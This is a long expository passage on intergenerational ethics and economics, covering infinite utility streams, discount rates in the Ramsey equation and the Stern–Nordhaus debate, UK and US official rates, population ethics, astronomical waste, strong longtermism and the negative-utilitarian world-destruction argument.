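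Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking without scores exists, but the proof relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without showing how to construct them. Zame (2007), in *Can Intergenerational Equity Be Operationalized?*, and Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering Infinite Utility Streams Comes at the Cost of a Non-Ramsey Set*, showed that any ranking that satisfies both requirements and can be described explicitly must leave some pairs of streams unranked. So nobody can write down a complete ranking of this kind for an optimiser to use.

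These theorems matter less for any particular choice, because they concern rankings of every possible endless stream. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, point out that Frank Ramsey had found optimal saving plans without discounting in 1928 by considering a narrower set of streams. They also report that Diamond himself didn't think the results should settle whether to discount the wellbeing of later generations. Even an incomplete criterion can easily compare a one-time sacrifice followed by a permanent gain with having neither.

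### What the alternative criteria permit

Ramsey avoided infinite totals by adding up how far each moment falls short of "bliss", the highest attainable wellbeing, and minimising that sum. Koopmans replaced bliss with the highest level that an economy can sustain indefinitely. In 1965 von Weizsäcker proposed overtaking, the comparison of running totals from the previous section. It satisfies equal treatment and the Pareto principle, so it must be incomplete. For example, it can't rank 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … against 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, because the sequence with the larger running total changes at every step. It can still evaluate a one-time sacrifice for a permanent gain, and it leads to Koopmans's conclusion without infinite sums.

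Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, starts from two different axioms: neither the present nor the future should have a dictatorial role. The present is a dictator if changes that affect only sufficiently distant generations can never reverse a preference between two streams. This is true of a discounted sum when wellbeing is bounded. The future is a dictator if changes that affect only generations near the present can never reverse one, as happens with a long-run average. A mixture satisfies both axioms:

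(1−ω) × (discounted sum) + ω × (long-run level of wellbeing),

where ω is between 0 and 1. If we scale the discount weights so that they add up to 1, a one-time cost C is worth paying for a permanent gain b when

C < bγ/(1−γ) + bω/((1−ω)(1−γ)).

For b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the break-even cost is 199 at ω = 0.5 and 999 at ω = 0.9. The cost is finite, but it depends on ω, which the axioms don't determine.

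Even this limit disappears if the agent can choose when to act. Delay shrinks the discounted net loss and leaves the long-run gain unchanged. With the same b and γ, any sacrifice above 99 is better made later than now. Even a sacrifice of a trillion becomes worthwhile if it is made late enough, but there is always a better date after that, as with Pollock's wine. Asheim, an economist at the University of Oslo, observes that Chichilnisky's axioms protect the present and the infinitely distant future but not the generations in between, so the criterion may have no optimal stream in growth models.

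In *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2012) use a condition called Hammond Equity for the Future. If the present generation makes a sacrifice, all later generations gain equally, and the present generation is still better off than they are, the condition requires the new stream of wellbeing to be ranked at least as good as the old one. In the class of criteria they derive, the present generation's wellbeing counts only if the future is better off than the present. These criteria also satisfy both of Chichilnisky's axioms.

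Under such a criterion, the acceptable sacrifice depends on who is better off to begin with. Suppose the present generation is D units of wellbeing above all later ones, which are equal to each other. One simple member of the class ignores the present while it is ahead, and otherwise gives it weight 1−γ and the future weight γ. The break-even cost is then

D + bγ/(1−γ).

With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, a present generation that is 50 units ahead should give up to 149 units, and one with no advantage should give up to 99. The richer generation should give up its first 50 units even if b is tiny, so the criterion protects a poor first generation much better than a rich one.

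To get this result, Asheim and colleagues have to reject one of Koopmans's conditions, that a trade-off between the first two generations shouldn't depend on how later ones fare. They consider that condition ethically doubtful anyway, because a sacrifice by a rich generation for a poor one seems more urgent if everyone afterwards will be poor too.

### An end at an unknown date

Chichilnisky and colleagues keep equal weight and drop the assumption that humanity lasts for ever. They imagine an impartial person who chooses a policy without knowing whose life they will lead. With infinitely many possible people, this person can't have an equal chance of being each of them. If every chance is zero the total is zero, and if every chance is the same positive number the total is infinite. Chichilnisky and colleagues therefore equalise the chances conditional on a person's generation arriving before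 extinction. Let σₜ be the probability that humanity survives to generation t, and nₜ the size of that generation. Each person's chance is then proportional to σₜ, and the chances can add up to 1 only if

σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + …

is finite. This sum is the expected number of people who will ever live. Survival must therefore become unlikely faster than the population grows. If each generation has a 99% chance of being followed by another and the population grows by 0.5% per generation, the sum is about 198 times the size of the first generation. If the population grows by 2%, the sum is infinite.

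The other main condition is that each person's wellbeing has an upper and a lower bound, because otherwise wellbeing could grow faster than the chance of survival falls. Non-existence counts as zero. Under these conditions, expected total wellbeing is finite for every policy. Chichilnisky and colleagues prove that the resulting ranking is complete, continuous and sensitive, and that it treats generations equally apart from their chance of existing. They assume that people's actions have at most a negligible effect on that chance.

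This makes the equal-weight sum coherent, but the sum can still require extreme sacrifices. Suppose wellbeing runs from −1 to 1, and the expected number of later people is a million times the present population. Moving everyone alive from the top of the scale to the bottom then increases the expected total if each later person gains more than 0.000002. Chichilnisky and colleagues respond to the objection about excessive sacrifice by arguing that cheaper wind and solar power, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, have reduced the sacrifices that climate policy requires. This response applies only to climate policy, and it doesn't limit how much present people should give up if another opportunity requires a greater sacrifice.

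The result also assumes that humanity will eventually end. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that it never does, the expected number of people is infinite, and a permanent gain again justifies any finite cost. Chichilnisky and colleagues suggest using the mixed criterion here, with ω as the probability that extinction never comes. This criterion values an endless future by its long-run level of wellbeing rather than its total. For an act available only now, with b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the one-in-a-billion chance raises the break-even cost under this criterion from 99 to 99.0000001.

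## What one generation should pay for a permanent gain

Governments that plan railways, flood defences or climate policy need a finite limit on how much to give up for a lasting benefit. They usually set it by discounting future benefits at a yearly interest rate r, so they would pay at most b/r for a permanent gain of b per year. Economists disagree about how high r should be when the cost and the benefit fall on different generations.

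### The Ramsey equation

Suppose a society consumes a little less this year and invests the difference at a yearly return r. Next year it can consume more, but the extra consumption counts for less than what it gave up: by ρ because of pure time preference, and by about ηg if consumption per person grows at a rate g. The society is saving the right amount when the return just makes up for both:

r = ρ + ηg.

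This is the Ramsey equation. The Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2006 study of climate economics for the British government, used ρ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives a rate of 1.4%. The economist Martin Weitzman, who reviewed the study, guessed that most climate economists of the time would have chosen ρ = 2%, η = 2 and g = 2%, which gives 6%. A permanent yearly gain is worth about 71 times its size at Stern's rate and 17 times at Weitzman's. For a single benefit a century away, the gap is much wider, about a hundredfold according to *Debating Climate Economics* (Ackerman 2007), a report for Friends of the Earth that largely sides with Stern.

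The equation also determines how much a society should save. Suppose each unit of capital produces α units of output a year and there is no technical progress. If society saves a share s of its income, then capital, income and consumption all grow at the rate sα. The return on saving is α, so the Ramsey equation becomes α = ρ + ηsα, and

s = (α − ρ)/(ηα).

With ρ = 0 this reduces to s = 1/η, whatever the value of α. More productive capital makes saving more rewarding but also makes later generations richer, and the two effects cancel. At η = 1.5 the society should save two thirds of its income, and at η = 2 it should save half. At η = 1 the formula gives a saving rate of 100%, leaving nothing to consume, so there is no best plan.

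Arrow calls a savings rate of two thirds "an incredible and unacceptable strain", but in this model Arrow's own ρ of 1% only lowers the rate from 67% to 53% when η = 1.5 and capital returns 5% a year.

The economist Partha Dasgupta raised the same objection against Stern, whose values imply saving 98% of income at a 5% return. Brad DeLong replied that this figure comes from leaving out technical progress. If technology alone raises consumption by 1.3% a year and a third of all income goes to owners of capital, the savings rate that fits Stern's 1.4% return is 1/3 × 1.3/1.4, or about 31%, which is high but not absurd. DeLong's reply works because ordinary investments return less as a society makes more of them, so it doesn't answer the objection for a single opportunity to buy a permanent gain.

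### A small loss that starts in 2200

William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, made the objection with an example in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007). Suppose scientists find a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will reduce world consumption by 0.1% forever, starting in 2200, and we can remove it now with a single payment. Nordhaus calculates that under Stern's assumptions we should pay up to 56% of one year's world consumption.

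The break-even rule gives this result in a few steps. At η = 1, wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, so losing 0.1% of consumption reduces wellbeing equally for rich and poor people. Growth therefore drops out of the calculation, and only ρ matters. A ρ of 0.1% a year corresponds to γ = 0.999. If the loss began next year, its discounted total would be

bγ/(1−γ) = 0.001 × 0.999/0.001 = 0.999,

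measured in years of present consumption. The 200-year delay multiplies this by γ²⁰⁰, or about 0.819, which leaves 0.818. If every unit given up today hurt equally, we should therefore pay 81.8% of a year's consumption. But giving up a second half of one's income hurts much more than giving up the first. With logarithmic wellbeing, the largest acceptable share x satisfies ln(1−x) = −0.818, which gives x = 0.56.

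Someone who now lives on $10,000 would have to live on $4,400 for a year. In return, people in 2200, who would have about $130,000 each, would avoid losing $130 a year. Half the value gained from the payment comes from years after about 2890.

An earlier draft, Nordhaus's *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), used different numbers, assuming a loss of 0.01% and arriving at 15% of world consumption, about twice what this derivation gives. The draft also shows the same effect in Stern's own results. In one of the Review's scenarios, average losses are below 1% of output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200, yet the Review reports them as equivalent to losing 14.4% of consumption every year from now on.

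Even if there is only a 10% chance that the wrinkle exists, the total falls to 0.0818 and we should still pay about 8% of a year's world consumption to be rid of it. Moving its start from 2200 to 2400 lowers the payment only to about 6.5%. With the 2200 start, a new study that raised the probability from 10% to 15% would raise the payment to about 12%. Nordhaus says such decisions are on a hair trigger and warns that the same reasoning could lead countries to start preventive wars over dangers that might arise a century or more from now. Such a war would do immediate and certain harm, yet the estimate used to justify it could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

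Another reason to refuse the payment doesn't depend on time preference. If a fund reliably earned 5% a year, roughly the market return that Nordhaus starts from, we could fully compensate everyone after 2200 by setting aside about 0.002% of one year's consumption today. Even someone who gives all generations equal weight should then prefer the fund to the 56% payment. Stern's rate applies to a society that has already invested so much that further investments return only 1.4%, and at that return the fund would cost a little over 80% of a year's consumption. The argument's weakness is that nobody knows how to keep a fund safe for two centuries, let alone for ever.

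### The case against pure time preference

Many of the economists who developed this theory thought ρ should be zero. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", and Roy Harrod called pure time preference a polite name for rapacity. They argued that moral judgments may treat people differently only because of morally relevant facts about them, such as being poor, and that being born later is not such a fact. Stern uses the example of grandchildren. With ρ at 1.5%, a life lived fifty years later counts only about half as much as one's own.

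The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, accepts that we often have good reasons to give less weight to distant effects, but argues that time is never one of them. Forecasts usually become less reliable with distance, but some become more reliable, so we should discount them for unreliability rather than for time. Later people may also be richer, so a given sum would benefit them less. The ηg term captures this reason for discounting, which disappears if they turn out to be poorer.

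Parfit treats returns on investment the same way. Suppose a policy will cause birth defects, and we intend to compensate the victims. Compensating a child born in twenty years is cheaper than compensating one born next year, because the money can earn interest in the meantime, but the later defect is no less bad for the child. If we don't intend to pay compensation, the interest is irrelevant. Likewise, the fund for the wrinkle is a reason to refuse the payment only if someone actually sets it up.

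Special ties to our own descendants don't justify a constant discount rate either. We may care more about our children than our grandchildren, but hardly more about the fifth generation than the sixth. These ties also don't make it more acceptable to inflict severe harm on strangers. Parfit compares discounting for time with caring less about the effects of our acts "at a rate of n percent per yard". Distance in space also correlates with things that matter morally, but nobody proposes discounting for it.

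This leaves the argument from excessive sacrifice, which is Arrow's reason for a positive ρ. Parfit replies that what we believe is that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount for the others, not that later benefits matter less, and that we should say so directly. Suppose the same sacrifice could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later. A limit on sacrifice gives us no reason to prevent the minor one instead of the major one, but a discount rate could lead us to do so.

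I find no good answer to this in Arrow's lecture, but a limit on sacrifice needs details that Parfit doesn't supply.

A limit on sacrifice has to cover a generation's total, because a limit on each act would still allow a long series of them. Someone also has to choose the size of the limit, and summing wellbeing doesn't help with that choice.

Without such a limit, Stern's position depends heavily on the one reason for discounting that it accepts, the risk of extinction. The Review's ρ of 0.1% represents the yearly chance of human extinction, or an h of about 10% per century. Ackerman calls the figure arbitrary. If the yearly risk were 0.05%, the largest acceptable payment for the wrinkle would rise from 56% to 84%.

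### Replacing discounting with curvature

The Ramsey equation has two terms, so a planner who rejects pure time preference can still get a high discount rate by choosing a high η. Nordhaus tests this with a climate model in a 2007 article. In the standard run, the best carbon price for 2015 is $35 per ton of carbon. With Stern's values of ρ = 0.1% and η = 1, it is $360. When Nordhaus keeps ρ at 0.1% but raises η to 3, the price falls back to $36. He concludes that a modeller cannot choose ρ and η independently if the model is to match observed returns and growth rates.

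The effect on the wrinkle is even larger. The next table gives the largest payment each set of values justifies, as a share of one year's consumption.

| ρ | η | Yearly growth | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | any | 56% |
| 1% | 1 | any | 1.3% |
| 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | about 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 1.3% | about 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 3 | none | 38% |

A high η makes the payment tiny only because the people who benefit are about thirteen times richer than we are. The last two rows show the payment without that growth. If growth stops, it goes back up to 38%. If consumption per person shrinks by 0.05% a year for ever, the discounted loss becomes infinite, and any payment short of everything is too small. Pure time preference limits the payment even without growth.

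A high η also affects how we should treat people alive today. An extra pound is worth twice as much to someone with half the income if η = 1, and eight times as much if η = 3. Dasgupta, who agrees with Stern that ρ should be near zero, recommends an η between 2 and 4 out of concern for the poor. Stern replies that anyone who accepts such values should also support very radical redistribution from rich to poor now.

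Asheim and Buchholz (2000), in *The Malleability of Undiscounted Utilitarianism as a Criterion of Intergenerational Justice*, prove a general result about curvature. They start with an example in which two generations share 2 units of output, and each unit the first generation leaves unconsumed becomes 4 units for the second. The best plan gives 1 unit to the first generation and 4 to the second if wellbeing is the square root of consumption and the second generation's wellbeing counts half. The same plan is best if wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption and both generations count equally.

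Their theorem extends this to endless time. It covers plans in which consumption never falls and which are efficient, meaning that no generation could have more without another having less. For any such plan, there is a utility function that makes it the single best plan without discounting. In such a plan, a unit of consumption has a lower price the later it arrives. Asheim and Buchholz construct a utility function whose slope at each generation's level of consumption matches the price at that date. Because prices fall over time and consumption doesn't, extra consumption is worth less to richer generations, as a utility function of the usual shape requires.

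They prove this for three kinds of economy: one with fixed returns in each period, one in which returns fall as capital accumulates, and one that also depends on an exhaustible resource such as oil. In the third, any constant positive discount rate eventually drives consumption towards zero, even when the economy could sustain a decent level for ever. Discounting there protects the first generation by impoverishing later ones, a drawback that curvature doesn't have.

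But the theorem doesn't tell a planner which utility function to use. One has to know which plan is acceptable before choosing the function that recommends it. A plan in which the first generation gives up nearly everything and all later ones prosper can be efficient and never involves a fall in consumption, so some utility function recommends that plan as well. Asheim and Buchholz acknowledge that equal weighting "has no bite" beyond efficiency and equal treatment unless we have some independent view about curvature. And a function that gives moderate advice in one economy may give extreme advice when growth stops or a new opportunity appears, as the table shows. (A later section covers curved and bounded objectives for AI agents.)

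Stern's main conclusion about climate policy is less sensitive to ρ and η than the payment for the wrinkle, which depends almost entirely on them. In the Review's central case, climate damage is equivalent to losing 10.9% of consumption, while cutting emissions costs about 1% of output. Raising ρ to 1.5% lowers the damage to 3.3%, and raising η to 2 lowers it to 3.4%. According to Ackerman, Arrow later calculated that with η = 2 and a climate that responds strongly to greenhouse gases, Stern's programme passes a cost-benefit test for any ρ below 8.5%. A policy can pass at ordinary discount rates if it prevents large losses within a century or two.

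### What a generation may keep for itself

Arrow's agent-relative morality gives a reason for restraint without assuming that later people matter less. Arrow concludes that we needn't fully comply with the demand to treat everyone equally, and notes that Samuel Scheffler, among others, had made the same point. Each generation can be modelled as giving itself full weight and every later generation the same lower weight, β. Arrow cites a survey by Cropper, Aydede and Portney that fits this pattern, in which respondents gave benefits a hundred years away only slightly more weight than benefits two hundred years away.

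Each generation applies these weights from its own standpoint, so each saves less than its predecessors would have liked. The result can resemble ordinary discounting. Suppose capital left untouched doubles over a generation, η is 2 and β is 1/2. If every generation expects its successors to behave as it does, consumption grows by about 28% per generation, compared with 41% if every generation gave later ones full weight. A single planner with a constant discount factor of 0.82 per generation would choose the same path. If a generation lasts thirty years, that is a ρ of about 0.7% a year, even though each generation in the example gives all later generations the same weight.

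Removing the wrinkle is irreversible, so Arrow's game between generations doesn't cover it, and only the lower weight, β, still applies. With Stern's other assumptions, a β of 1/2 reduces the largest payment from 56% to about 34%, and reducing it to 8% requires a β of about 1/10.

### Official discount rates in 2025 and 2026

In 2003, the US government told agencies to discount effects on investment at 7% a year and effects on consumption at 3%. The Biden administration replaced both rates with 2% in November 2023, and early in 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 rules. A permanent yearly gain is worth 50 times its annual amount at a 2% discount rate and about 14 times at 7%.

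Accounts of expert opinion on this change conflict. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports wide support for 2% among economists and philosophers. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, by one of the experts the government asked to review the proposal, reports that most of the reviewers considered the new approach to discounting ill-advised. Market evidence doesn't settle the matter, because returns differ between markets. Arrow notes that American companies earned high returns on capital while short-term government bonds returned about 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978.

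Britain lowered its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% in its autumn Budget and will review the rate every five years, according to the University of York (2026). The old rate was made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth at η = 1, and 1% for catastrophic risk. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended keeping pure time preference at 0.5%, raising η to 1.25 and lowering expected growth to 1.5%. They then subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the possibility of rare economic disasters is a reason to save more. They rounded the result, 1.875%, up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, survey answers and foreign practice. Adding 1% for the risk of a typical project gives the new rate of 3%.

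Freeman and Groom report strong and often conflicting opinions on the subject, and they treat both 0% and 0.5% as plausible values for ρ, well below the 2% that Weitzman attributed to climate economists in 2007. With Freeman and Groom's values for ρ, η and growth, the wrinkle would justify paying about 2% of one year's consumption. That is far less than 56%, but still a lot to pay to avoid a loss of one part in a thousand that starts in two centuries.

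They also recommend lower rates for more distant effects: 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76. On this schedule, a gain of 1 a year for 125 years is worth about 35 today. For projects that help mainly in disasters, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommend rates 1.5 percentage points lower throughout, which raises the value of the same gain to about 64. Such projects help people when they are poorest, so the ηg term lowers the discount rate.

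Freeman and Groom do not recommend any discount rate for periods beyond 125 years. Small errors in the rate compound over such periods until they dominate the result, so they want officials to analyse the effects on wellbeing explicitly. They consider standard discounting the wrong tool for extinction and other irreversible changes, and prefer methods that put a value on keeping options open.

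## Summing over future lives

Freeman and Groom recommend analysing effects on wellbeing explicitly for the very long term. To do this, officials need a rule for combining the wellbeing of different numbers of people at different dates. Population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, offers several. The choice determines the size of b in the break-even rule, and sometimes whether a lasting change counts as a gain.

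### Duration, numbers and wellbeing

The total view, the population ethics of undiscounted utilitarianism, adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives:

total value = duration × people alive × average wellbeing.

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents this product as the area under a curve of humanity's value at each moment in time. A permanent gain of b raises the whole curve by b, so it is again worth bT over T centuries, and twice as much if the future is twice as long.

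Suppose a reform makes every later life 0.01% better, and humanity lasts another 10,000 centuries, roughly the lifespan of a typical species. With a constant population, the reform is worth as much as one century of everyone's wellbeing, so people today should be willing to give up all their own wellbeing for it. If humanity lasts 20,000 centuries, a reform half as good justifies the same sacrifice. A larger future population has the same effect when each person benefits, because the total gain is the gain per person times the number of people.

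### One very long life

The same multiplication applies within a single life. J. M. E. McTaggart argued in *The Nature of Existence* (1927) that an oyster-like life, with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain, would be better than the best human life if it lasted long enough. He expected some moralists to find this conclusion repugnant, but he accepted it.

In a 1997 story by the philosopher Roger Crisp, quoted in *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, an angel offers a soul the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at 77, or the life of an oyster, whose mild pleasure can last as long as the soul likes. If a year as Haydn is worth 1,000 units and a year as the oyster is worth 0.01, the oyster's life has the higher total after 7.7 million years. The blog post favours choosing the oyster's life.

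*Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 2004) compares a "Century of Ecstasy" with a "Drab Eternity", an endless life that contains nothing bad and whose only pleasures are muzak and potatoes. Parfit would choose the century, and denies that any amount of muzak could be as good. This view is hard to defend because good things form a fairly smooth continuum, with Haydn a little below Mozart and other music a little below Haydn. Suppose we repeatedly make a life 1% worse per year and twice as long. Each change looks like an improvement, but after about 460 of them a year is worth only a hundredth of what it was. Anyone who prefers the original life has to reject at least one of these changes.

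### The repugnant conclusion over time

Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" is that for any population of, say, ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. This follows from the total view because enough small amounts of wellbeing add up to more than any fixed large amount.

The extra people can also live later instead of all at once. Suppose each life lasts one century, ten billion people live in each century, and life stops being worth living at wellbeing level 0. Ten centuries at level 50 have a total wellbeing of 5 trillion, while 1,000 centuries at level 1 have a total of 10 trillion. The total view therefore favours the longer future, even though each life in it is much worse.

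Parfit says that limited resources prevent us from facing such a choice in practice, because it takes a lot of resources just to make a life worth living. In a simple model, humanity lives off a fixed stock of resources, so consuming more slowly makes the future longer. Each person's wellbeing is the logarithm of their consumption relative to the threshold at which life becomes worth living. Total wellbeing is then highest when everyone consumes about 2.7 times the threshold, however large the stock. A society that consumes 100 times the threshold could therefore raise its total eightfold by becoming much poorer and lasting about 37 times as long. This policy is extreme, but people's lives would still be better than barely worth living.

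Rejecting the total view isn't enough to avoid the conclusion. Parfit's "mere addition" argument works over time too:

1. Start with ten centuries at level 50.
2. Add 990 later centuries at level 0.5. These lives are worth living and harm nobody, so it is hard to believe that the addition makes things worse.
3. Now put all 1,000 centuries at level 1. This raises the total from 995 to 1,000 and removes all inequality, so it looks like an improvement.

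The long, poor future is then no worse than the short, rich one. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, report formal proofs that avoiding the repugnant conclusion requires giving up some other principle.

Parfit suggests that a change may be for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, even when it greatly benefits people overall, though he admits that this view can seem "crazy". *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) describes a related formal view that gives each life one score for higher goods and another for lower pleasures, then sums each score separately across lives. Lower pleasures matter only when the totals for higher goods are equal. This blocks the repugnant conclusion, but in its simplest form it justifies giving up any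 amount of ordinary comfort, for any length of time, for the slightest increase in higher goods.

### Astronomical waste

If humanity could settle other star systems, the number of people alive would be far larger and delay would be very costly. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, puts the number of stars in our local supercluster of galaxies at 10¹³. If each could support ten billion biological humans, every second of delay in settling them would cost more than 10¹³ potential lives. With simulated minds, the figure is about 10²⁹ per second, or 10³⁸ per century. (Writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, but Bostrom's term refers to the cost of delay.)

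Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety ahead of rapid technological development, even though these figures seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while we can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He values a reduction of one percentage point in existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential, at more than ten million years of delay. If a settled future lasts a billion years at a steady level, one percent of it is ten million years. Even on the biological estimate, a delay of that length forgoes about 3 × 10²⁷ lives.

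Ord's curve shows why improving humanity's chance of survival is worth more than speeding up progress. If humanity's end date is fixed, bringing all progress forward by a year in effect replaces one year at today's level with one more year at the final level, a gain that doesn't grow with the length of the future. If progress also brings the end forward by a year, humanity loses a year. By contrast, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of the whole future by 1.25%, however long that future is.

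### The argument for strong longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, turn the size of the future into an argument about how to spend money now. Strong longtermism makes two claims about our most important decisions: the options that are near-best overall are also near-best for the far future, and most of their benefits arise there. The far future here begins about a century from now. The argument has four premises:

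1. The expected number of future lives is vast.
2. The world could soon settle into one of several very long-lasting states that differ greatly in value, such as human extinction or survival.
3. Society can spend money now to make a better state more likely.
4. The expected far-future benefit of this spending is many times the largest near-future benefit available.

For the first premise, Greaves and MacAskill use a main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth for 10,000 centuries with ten billion lives in each. The largest scenarios dominate any average across scenarios. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the average.

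The near-future benchmark is bednets against malaria, which save about one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The next table compares this with the expected number of lives that $100 saves or adds in the far future.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extinction by pandemic | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
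| Preventing catastrophe from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, only spending on AI does better than bednets. That result assumes that a billion dollars would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and Greaves and MacAskill say no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. The argument therefore depends either on a future much larger than 10¹⁴ lives or on expert judgment about AI.

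It also assumes zero pure time preference; Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat it. (The next section examines its assumptions about tiny probabilities and lasting effects.)

The fourth premise covers only far-future benefits that society can get without net harm in the near future, but the total view has no such restriction. Under that view, with 10²⁴ lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred trillion is worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

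Greaves and MacAskill need a further argument to get from what is best to what we ought to do. They claim that we ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, doing so breaks no serious moral constraint, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They also claim that our most important decisions meet these conditions. They deny that the argument could justify atrocities, because some prohibitions may be absolute or nearly so, and another option can almost always achieve a similar long-term good without breaking them. But an optimiser that maximises total value has no prohibitions unless someone adds them, and in a particular case there may be no such alternative.

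In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that high stakes make constraints and personal prerogatives insignificant. Greaves and Tarsney argue more narrowly, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, which applies to a few choices and at the current level of spending. Greaves and MacAskill themselves are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term projects.

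### Two choices under six views

To compare the total view with its rivals, take two choices that use the same ten billion people per century.

- **The costly act.** Humanity will last ten centuries at level 50. The present generation can lower its own wellbeing from 50 to 10, and humanity will then last 1,000 centuries, with every later one at 50.
- **The swap.** Humanity can have ten centuries at level 50 or 1,000 centuries at level 1.

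The average view ranks futures by average wellbeing per life, here counting lives from now on. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount, here 5, from each life's wellbeing before adding. Variable-value views give extra lives less weight the more lives there are. One simple version multiplies average wellbeing by 100N/(N+100), where N is the number of centuries, so the multiplier never reaches 100. Person-affecting views evaluate outcomes by how they affect particular people, and the strict version in the table counts only people alive now. Negative utilitarianism minimises suffering. To apply it, we assume that every life contains 2 units of suffering, except the drab lives at level 1, which contain none.

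| View | Costly act: refuse / accept | Swap: short and rich / long and poor |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 / **49,960** | 500 / **1,000** |
| Average | **50** / 49.96 | **50** / 1 |
| Critical level of 5 | 450 / **44,960** | **450** / −4,000 |
| Variable value | 455 / **4,542** | **455** / 91 |
| Person-affecting (strict) | **50** / 10 | **50** / 1 |
| Negative | **−20** / −2,000 | −20 / **0** |

Higher scores are better, and the better option is in bold. The critical-level and variable-value views justify the present sacrifice without favouring the long, poor future, and many people would consider both answers right. But each rival to the total view leads to its own extreme policies.

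### Ending at a peak

Suppose humanity has reached level 50 and every later century will be at level 49. These later lives would be excellent, but they would lower the average, so on the average view it would be better if nobody had any more children. Parfit makes the same objection by imagining a world where only people in the best-off nation, such as Norway, have children.

Counting past people can also reverse the average view's verdict against the costly act. If we include a hundred billion past people who lived at level 20, accepting the sacrifice raises the average from 35 to 49.7. The right choice today would then depend on how well people lived in the distant past.

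Some versions of the average view average over the people alive at each moment. Parfit points out that on such a view it would be better if everyone except the best-off dropped dead. Averaging over whole lives avoids this, because an early death makes a good life worse. Ord's framework allows a view that takes the average at each moment and then sums these averages over time. On this view population size doesn't matter but duration does, so the long, poor future again scores higher, by 1,000 to 500.

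The variable-value view works much like the total view when few people have lived and like the average view when many have. After 1,000 centuries at level 50, the score is about 4,545. Another 1,000 centuries at level 45 would lower it to about 4,524, so on this view humanity should end after the first 1,000.

Critical-level utilitarianism never recommends ending a future of lives above the critical level. But it ranks the long, poor future, which scores −4,000, below immediate extinction, even though every life in that future is worth living. It also ranks that future below 39 centuries of terrible lives at level −95, which score −3,900. Mogensen adds that most wild animals plausibly fall below any critical level high enough to block the repugnant conclusion, which would mean the world would be better without them. A lower critical level for simpler animals avoids this result, but it implies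 that a large enough number of ants with lives barely worth living is better than any human population.

### Counting only some people

Bostrom shows how a huge future can dominate even the strict person-affecting view, which gives no weight to the creation of new people. If people alive today have even a 1% chance of living until humanity settles the galaxy, each might gain billions of years of subjective experience. That chance may outweigh everything else in their expected wellbeing. They would then have a reason to hurry, and to accept some extra risk of extinction to reach life-extending technology before they die.

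Less strict versions include future people but treat adding happy lives as neutral. According to Greaves and MacAskill, such views can still support spending to reduce some risks from AI. A large population might exist whether or not an AI system, or a dictator using one, took permanent control, but the takeover could affect how well those people live.

Many philosophers combine this neutrality with the judgment that adding miserable lives makes things worse. Together, these views appear to favour extinction, since some future people will be miserable and the happiness of the rest counts for nothing. Mogensen replies that this inference assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall. Supporters of neutrality can use the mere addition argument to reject that assumption. It starts from neutral additions and concludes that the long, poor future is no worse than the short,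 rich one, even though people in the first ten centuries lose almost everything. But neutral additions can also cancel good things, so the view may be unable to rank survival above extinction even if everyone in the future would flourish.

### The world-destruction argument

Negative utilitarianism has the most notorious implication, which the philosopher R. N. Smart illustrated in 1958 by imagining a weapon that could kill all human beings instantly and painlessly. A negative utilitarian should apparently use it, because everyone would suffer at least a little if they lived on. Mogensen points out that the view supports the extinction of all beings that can suffer, and human extinction only as part of that. Parfit considers the defence that nobody could destroy all life painlessly, but rejects it because a negative utilitarian would still have to regret that this was impossible.

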